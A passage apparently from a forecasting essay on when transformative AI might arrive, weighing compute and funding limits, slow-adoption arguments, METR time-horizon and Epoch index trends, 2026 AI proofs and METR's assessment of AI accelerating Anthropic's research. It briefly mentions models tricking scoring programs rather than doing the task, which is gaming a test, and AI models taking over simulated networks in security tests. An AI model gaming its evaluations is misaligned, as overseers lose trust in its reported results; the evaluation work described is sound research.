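Suppose, for illustration, that AI uses 5% of some input, that its use triples every year and that the supply grows by 20% a year. AI would then need the entire supply in about 3.3 years, or in five years if its share started at 1%. Once AI was using the entire supply, its use could grow by only 20% a year, however much companies were willing to pay.

Money could run short before chips or power do. According to 80,000 Hours, the next large step, around 2032, might be a single model that costs $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train, and investors would want strong evidence that it could replace human labour on a massive scale.

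In autumn 2026 investors became more nervous. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centres. Later in November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system.

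Lower share prices make it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling shares, which hurts most if the company spends more than it earns. Data centres that are already running keep their chips, so the falls are weak evidence of how much compute developers will have in 2027. They are more worrying for 2030, by which time developers would need trillions of dollars from the same investors. Forecasts of the industry's income have been too low before. 80,000 Hours cites forecasters, fairly optimistic about AI's abilities, who predicted at the start of 2025 that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would rise to $16 billion that year, but it reached $30 billion.

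The supply of chips also limits how long a model can think about each question. 80,000 Hours attributes more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models to extra thinking time. Developers could go from almost no thinking time to about a minute per question, but the world does not have enough chips to give every question a hundred minutes. Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning might use compute only a millionth as efficiently as the older method of training a model to predict the next word. After hundreds of pages of reasoning, a model may learn only whether its final answer was right, not which step went wrong.

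These limits have loosened quickly so far. In late 2024 OpenAI spent about $4,500 a question to pass a difficult reasoning test, and a year later it matched the result for $11 a question. 80,000 Hours has since added that Ord's estimate rests on little data from early models and may be too pessimistic. It also noted that when returns diminished, AI companies had repeatedly found something new to scale, moving from next-word prediction to human feedback and then to reasoning. Its presenter was not confident that the argument for a slowdown was right.

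How long a shortage would delay TED-AI depends heavily on whether researchers can keep improving their methods without much more hardware. To illustrate how better methods and more hardware interact, suppose that TED-AI needs a thousand times the effective compute of today's best models, though nobody knows the real figure.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain from better methods | Years to a thousandfold increase |
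|---|---|---|
| 4.3-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.9 |
| 1.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 5.2 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 8.5 |
| None | 1.5-fold | 17 |

If only hardware slows, the delay is a little over two years. If methods also slow, because researchers cannot run enough experiments or because the best methods help only in very large training runs, TED-AI might arrive near the end of 2036 or much later.

The timing also depends on whether AI takes over AI research before the shortage becomes severe. If it does so in 2027 or 2028, the worst limits will still be ahead, and AI could look for ways around them. If it has not done so by about 2032, the wait could be long. 80,000 Hours thinks AGI would almost certainly still arrive, but at a pace set by how quickly chip factories are built. A forecaster who accepts this should put a good deal of probability on the next six years and spread much of the rest over the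 decades after them.

### Slow adoption and "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal", and Narayanan compares AI's likely effects to those of the Industrial Revolution. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, able to transform society by itself. They argue that a discovery affects the economy only after people have turned it into useful products and changed the way they work, which happens at a human pace. In an article published by O'Reilly, Narayanan gives reasoning models as an example of slow adoption. Sam Altman said that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users had been using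 them on a given day.

Programming should be the hardest case for this theory, since AI is unusually good at it and few regulations stand in the way. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. AI speeds up the building, but they argue that more capable models alone will not automate the other two parts. They also examined several layoffs that companies or newspapers had blamed on AI and found other causes, such as earlier overhiring or pressure from an investor. New York State requires companies to disclose whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026, only one company had reported that AI did, and that company accounted for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off.

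Measurements of programmers' output fit this picture. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan (2026) reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. A simple model shows how both figures could be true. If coding takes a fraction *f* of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, then

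increase in speed = 1 / (1 − f + f/2.8)

For this to equal 1.3, *f* must be about 0.36. Even if coding then took no time at all, releases would come only about 1.56 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 64% of the work. (The real limit may be different, since 180% is the top of the range the study found.)

Narayanan applies similar reasoning to AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI had automated, and Narayanan replied that automating tasks is not the same as speeding up progress. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly and leave them the essential but hard-to-define work in between. He points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and he worries that researchers who all use similar models will start to have similar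 ideas. He thinks superintelligence need not follow even if AI learns to improve itself, because "the bottlenecks are external".

Only this part of the theory could delay TED-AI itself, and it is also the least secure part. An AI company can adopt its own tools within days, without waiting for customers, regulators or a new generation of managers. By definition, a SAR would do both the clearly specified tasks and the vague work between them. Saying that people will always have to do that vague work is therefore predicting that nobody will build a SAR, and slow adoption elsewhere in the economy is poor evidence for that prediction.

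Narayanan has become more careful on this point. In the O'Reilly article, he did not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to the usual pattern. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he defended the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of such a break. He still maintained that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

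Narayanan and Kapoor never based their case on AI being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they warned that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood the argument. A company could build TED-AI in 2030 and most offices could still look much the same in 2035. The forecasters who expected TED-AI in 2030 would then be right, and so would Narayanan and Kapoor. But slow adoption could delay the technology itself if customers spend too little for developers to afford the next round of chips.

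### Sceptical predictions that events have overtaken

In the second half of 2025, many analysts concluded that AI would improve more slowly in 2026 because developers had used up the easy gains from longer thinking and reinforcement learning. Some commentators went further and wrongly took GPT-5 as a sign that progress had more or less stopped. 80,000 Hours set out the analysts' reasons in an episode recorded on 29 January 2026. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released much stronger coding models on the same day, and 80,000 Hours added an update before the end of February about how suddenly opinion had reversed. By the autumn, AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

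AI models beat a test called ARC-AGI-3 almost as quickly. It puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model must work out the rules and the goal for itself. When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1%, including Claude Opus 4.6, released only in February 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software for preserving its reasoning between moves, according to Brian Buntz (2026) in *Research & Development World*. However, players can see whether they have won a game, so the result is weaker evidence about work that nobody can easily check.

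Other sceptical claims have lasted better. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still could not do any 2022 job from start to finish, not even translation or customer support. That is compatible with rapid progress, because a job can include a hundred tasks that AI does well and one that it fails at.

The best-known sceptics, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, have also moved their forecasts earlier. They once thought that AI able to replicate a human worker was decades away, if possible at all. By January 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, both thought it was about ten years away. That would be around the end of 2036, more than a decade before the median date for high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' survey.

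## How fast measured capabilities have improved

Marcus and LeCun moved their forecasts after several years of rapid AI progress. How soon TED-AI could arrive depends partly on whether that progress is accelerating. TED-AI by 2036 would still be plausible if progress continued at its recent pace, but forecasts for 2027 depend on AI speeding up its own development. That should eventually appear as an upward bend in the measurements.

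### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters most often measure AI capabilities by time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model that goes from 60% to 70% on an ordinary benchmark has improved, but the score alone doesn't show what work it can now do. Kwa and colleagues instead rate each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it.

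METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that one very slow worker does not dominate the result, and uses estimates for tasks without reliable times. The AI model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

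METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

*H* is the 50% time horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *H*. β determines how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about three hours. These figures imply a β of roughly 0.83, and the same curve would put the model's 99% horizon at about four minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how much shorter the horizon becomes when failure has serious consequences.

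A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long a model works unattended. AI is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it can do. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

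### From two seconds to sixteen hours

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | About 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
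| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

METR originally estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 of the models. The doubling time over the whole period was 196 days, close to the original estimate. It was 131 days, a little over four months, for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, while doubling every four months multiplies it by eight.

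Some of this speed-up came from the new tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon and raised GPT-5's, which increased the estimated growth between the two models.

The scale may also exaggerate the change. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician William Fithian (2026), reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through that easier range in 2023 and 2024, when progress seemed to accelerate.

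But the fast rate continued afterwards. The horizon grew from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months. All of this growth was above the range that worried Fithian.

Errors in measuring how long tasks take people seem to affect the trend less than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in these human times and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger workers, which would also affect the doubling time.

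The time horizon is therefore good evidence that progress became faster around 2023 or 2024. The evidence for a second acceleration, in 2026, is much weaker. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd predicted from other test results that Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of about six hours, which he said would amount to six months of progress in two months. METR's figure was about half that, but still around three times the roughly one hour Todd gave for Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. The model may therefore have been ahead of the trend by less than he expected. Todd also thought Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which it could not keep doing with every model.

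By that point METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The interval for Opus 4.6 was already so wide that going from its lower end to its upper end would take more than a year of progress, even with a doubling every four months. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she explains that the tasks had become too easy to separate the newest models from one another.

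In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That growth is fast, but the forecasts for 2027 require more.

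### Extending the trend

If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

A full-time working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times Mythos Preview's 16 hours. Reaching it takes 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months at four months per doubling and about 24 months at seven. The table gives the same calculation for a 2,000-hour working year, and for 80% reliability, starting from three hours.

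| Target | Months at a four-month doubling | Months at a seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| A working month, 50% success | 13.5 | 24 |
| A working month, 80% success | 23 | 41 |
| A working year, 50% success | 28 | 49 |
| A working year, 80% success | 38 | 66 |

Counting from April 2026, the earliest of these dates is in mid-2027 and the latest is in late 2031. Even the old, slower trend would produce AI that usually completes year-long software tasks well before 2036. These projections don't establish what such a system could do outside software, and the trend might not last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an analysis from early 2026, expected the faster growth to end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of developers' compute and they could no longer scale it up tenfold at a time.

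The trend might also steepen. Todd reports a common view that an AI able to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should manage several months too, in which case each doubling would come sooner than the last. A reader of his article objected that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can finish a three-week feature cannot yet run a million-line project. The data cannot settle the argument. In 2025, plain exponential growth fitted METR's results much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. By April 2026, several kinds of accelerating curve predicted the later results about equally well.

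### How far the horizons apply to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, mostly involve software, and can be scored by a program. The people doing them have no background in the project, so METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. An employee who knows the code might do the same task much faster, and most jobs also involve other people and unwritten goals. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting levels.

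Even in programming, AI work that passes automatic tests is often not good enough to use. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which software maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed such tests and would have rejected about half. On the new tasks in METR's November update, models did worse at work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

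*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam (2026), reports the widest gap. OpenAI and Google have released figures on how long a task their models can complete in the companies' own work. Naam compared these figures with the 80% horizons expected from the models' scores on other benchmarks. The expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

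A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the gap stayed that size, real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months with a doubling time of four months, or three years with a doubling time of seven months. Neither delay would change a forecast for 2036 much. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If that continues, the dates in the table above are too early for real work, and the error grows every year. However, four months is a short period, and Naam's benchmark horizons were converted from other scores, not measured directly.

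### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining many benchmarks, using a method that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

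Here *C* is the model's capability (its index value), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all of them together using only benchmark scores, not release dates or compute. When *C* equals *D*, the model should score 50%. If a model's index value rises from 140 to 150, its expected score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, rises from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, a programming benchmark of the same difficulty, it rises only from 39% to 59%.

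The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary, so the important question is whether scores are rising faster over time. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index began, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined: the index, METR's time horizon, and a combination of mathematics tests. The study fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each data series, then checked how well each predicted the rest. On those three measures, the best prediction came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for older designs. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

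WeirdML, the one measure that did not show an acceleration, may differ because of how it tests models. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers have recently been training models. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which fits the sceptics' view that progress is fastest where answers are easy to check. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the study could have missed an acceleration.

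Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic difficulty in *General capability*. Nobody has a scale on which each unit is an equal gain in AI capability, in the way that each degree Celsius is an equal rise in temperature. Time horizons rise ever more steeply when plotted in hours and in a nearly straight line when plotted in doublings, so people can describe the same results as explosive or steady. This weakens any claim about the exact size of an acceleration, but it is less of a problem for the claim that something changed in 2024, because the trend bends at about the same time on several scales.

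The index shows little sign of a further change in 2026. Todd cites an outside estimate that put Mythos Preview on the existing trend, although Anthropic's internal version of the index put it well ahead. Developers can also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make the index overstate the models' abilities.

### The cost of a given score

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost about $7.70 in a year and 59 cents in two. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

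The price of reaching a given level of performance is still falling rapidly, but nobody can yet tell whether the fall has sped up, because estimates from 2025 were too far apart to serve as a baseline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls between about threefold and a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance. These figures also track only the price of matching an earlier result. Using the best model of the day has not become cheaper in the same way, and Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much as the model before it.

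### The proofs of 2026

In April 2025 Patel said that language models had memorised almost every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made one new discovery. Eighteen months later the models were settling some of the best-known open problems in mathematics and computer science.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, along with a version of the proof that a computer had checked line by line. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, a puzzle in which one looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. It held that every method of solving these puzzles needs exponential time. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. Anthropic had its own refutation. According to the company's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal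 Claude model found the main algorithm on 16 October without human input. Luck is not a good explanation, since the two companies refuted the hypothesis independently within days of each other.

In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The same month OpenAI completed an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices, a basic operation in computing, takes about n^2.25 steps (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*). OpenAI had published a method that fast in October, and in November it proved that no method can be faster. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude with a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

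These results show a faster rate in the simple sense that AI had solved no problems of this standing before 2026. How much faster is hard to say, because companies choose which problems to attempt and rarely publish the failures, so outsiders don't know how many attempts the successful proofs took. Progress has also been uneven. AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich an equation's rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. But Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* reports that the searches relied on a technique from 2006, and nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

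### Whether discoveries have sped up overall

A few famous results could appear even when the overall rate of discovery is ordinary. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) therefore examines every public series of discoveries its researchers could find for a change in slope around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

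| What METR counted | Earlier rate | 2026 | Faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August | Yes, sharply |
| Security flaws in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August | Yes |
| New combinatorics papers | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July | Yes, but many may be minor |
| Ben Green's 100 open problems | Just under 2 solved a year | 3 solved or partly solved by August | Possibly |
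| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year | No visible change | No |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | Down 0.0024 since 2010 | No change by August | No |

The change was clearest in security. Almost every source showed an increase in reported flaws, though the rise was smaller for serious flaws than for minor ones, and the number that attackers were known to have used grew only slightly. AI was not always the obvious cause. Only 1.3% of the flaws that Microsoft disclosed in 2026 were credited even partly to AI, and companies had begun spending much more on looking for flaws. Controlled tests provide clearer evidence of AI's hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network, which nobody was defending, in every completed run. Before April, no model had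 beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

METR called the acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure, since more papers need not mean more knowledge. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined papers on arXiv, the main site where mathematicians and computer scientists post new work, and found no sign that each paper contained more results than before. The lists of open problems were better evidence, but they showed only three solutions found with AI's help, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. METR published before the autumn's proofs, which greatly strengthen the case for faster progress in mathematics.

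METR reported in August that every improvement to the matrix multiplication exponent had come from people and that the pace of improvement was not increasing. That held until October, when OpenAI published a method that lowered the exponent from about 2.371 to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large as all the improvements since 2010 combined. The method is a theoretical advance that applies to very large matrices, so it won't necessarily make today's computers faster.

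Six other data series on the efficiency of algorithms had also shown no clear acceleration. The one closest to AI development is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. Between 2019 and 2026 the required training time fell about 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. By August AI had made five credited contributions, which accounted for little of the total reduction. If AI were already greatly helping to find better training methods, we would expect it to have contributed more to this contest.

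METR found this puzzling, because other researchers had reported AI improving on the best known answer to every optimisation problem they tried. One possible explanation is that AI companies make such discoveries and keep them secret. They have an obvious reason to hide a cheaper way of training a model, but little reason to hide a proof. Anthropic has also restricted how much its public model Claude Fable 5 helps with frontier AI development, so people in a public contest may be working with weaker tools than Anthropic's own staff.

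## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Public contests show little about how much AI helps inside AI companies. Outsiders rely mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic for that, published on 5 November 2026, which led many forecasters to move their forecasts to 2027.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's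 internal systems or unreleased models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes scores for some unreleased Anthropic models. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and it offers two possible reasons why this is lower than 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores misleading.

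Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no other change in the rate. The unreleased internal models make that reading hard to maintain. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. If part of the rise was a jump, extending the 1.9-fold rate into 2027 would overstate future progress.

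METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which a program or another model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that progress on messier work may not have sped up at all. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it did not see a shortage of compute or data about to hold Anthropic back. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might soon.

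Outsiders can check very little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's conclusions to avoid helping other developers catch up. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for the 80% figure and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. The 1.9-fold measurement is therefore better supported than the explanation for it.

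Anthropic has a financial reason to exaggerate its progress, but in this case its public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

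### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's guess of 80% applies to the acceleration, which is the part of the pace above the old rate. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 1.9 and the acceleration is 0.9. With AI's contribution alone, the pace would be

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

This is the 1.7-fold figure that Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecasts. The table shows how it changes under METR's other estimates of the overall pace, and if AI's share is smaller.

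| Overall pace | AI-driven pace if AI's share is 80% | AI-driven pace if AI's share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's analyses) | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 (highest of METR's analyses) | 2.52 | 1.95 |

A speed-up of 1.2 times would have surprised few people. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected one of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. So the case for changing one's forecast depends heavily on whether the acceleration is close to twofold and whether AI is the main cause.

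Tadepalli's leading alternative explanation for the acceleration is faster growth in experimental compute, which is the compute used to test ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experimental compute. If experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly increased its experimental compute, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He expects experimental compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI does.

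His own figure supports a weaker conclusion. An increase from 1 to 1.24 is only about a quarter of the increase from 1 to 1.9, so experimental compute would have had to grow much faster than twice its usual rate to explain half of the larger increase. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it did. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes that only labour accelerated and that compute grew at its usual rate. If Anthropic bought more experimental compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI still indirectly caused the resulting acceleration. That kind of acceleration is less alarming, though, because it lasts only while the company can keep buying chips.

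Another explanation is that Anthropic's acceleration came from training models to reason on a large scale, as OpenAI's had earlier. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the public Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not speed up that much until late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough, so agents may not be needed to explain Anthropic's either. Epoch AI's study of capability trends supports part of this explanation, since it traced the earlier acceleration to reasoning models.

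METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80% figure is about what is keeping progress fast now. These views are consistent, but METR's reasons for them are redacted. nostalgebraist's explanation fits the public index scores about as well as METR's does.

Google DeepMind's recovery is further evidence against a large role for AI. If the company with the best internal AI gains the most from using it in research, companies with weaker models should fall steadily behind. Tadepalli had dismissed Google as a contender for that reason. In spring 2026 its public Gemini 3.5 Flash was far weaker than Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, but by November its newest Gemini models were scoring very well on benchmarks. Google's figures for research automation are also closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic.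 Tadepalli grants that Google's unreleased models are probably still behind. A company can also catch up by copying what worked elsewhere, so Google's recovery is better evidence about whether a leader can stay ahead than about whether AI speeds up the leader's research.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers' own work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates the size of this speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

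Overall progress, measured in effective compute, comes from more training compute and better methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must supply all of the extra progress. Let *p* be the new overall pace as a multiple of the old one, and *s* the share of the old progress that came from better methods. Methods must then improve *m* times as fast as before, where

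m = 1 + (p − 1) / s

If *p* is 2 and methods used to supply half of all progress, *m* is 3. If methods supplied two-thirds, *m* is 2.5. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments, and here Cotra uses a standard formula from economics called a Cobb-Douglas function:

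research output = labour^a × experimental compute^(1 − a)

With this formula, doubling both inputs doubles the output, and doubling only one raises it by less. More labour can always make up for a lack of compute, but each further cut in compute takes a larger increase in labour to offset. Cotra treats the two as about equally important, so *a* is one half. With compute fixed, labour must then increase by the square of the required speed-up, so making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

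The last step allows for diminishing returns, since each improvement takes more work to find than the one before. Normally, growth in staff and compute offsets this. But if methods improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers use up a year's worth of easy ideas in about five months, while the company has had only those five months to hire people. AI has to make up the difference, and its contribution must keep growing to hold the pace steady. Cotra thinks the labour uplift may need to be about 10 after several months of faster progress, though she stresses that the figure could be substantially higher or lower.

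A labour uplift of 10 is much more valuable than ten times as many researchers, because large teams spend time coordinating and some work has to happen in sequence. Cotra compares it to living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She doubts Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people.

The assumption about labour and compute is the least certain part of the calculation. The uplift needed before diminishing returns would be between 3.5 and 7.4 if *a* were 0.55, which Greenblatt has suggested, and between 8 and 27 if *a* were only a third. The formula itself could also be wrong. If each new idea needed a fixed amount of testing, extra labour would soon stop helping. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace compute,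 but its two versions of the analysis give conflicting answers.

### Whether researchers are really ten times as fast

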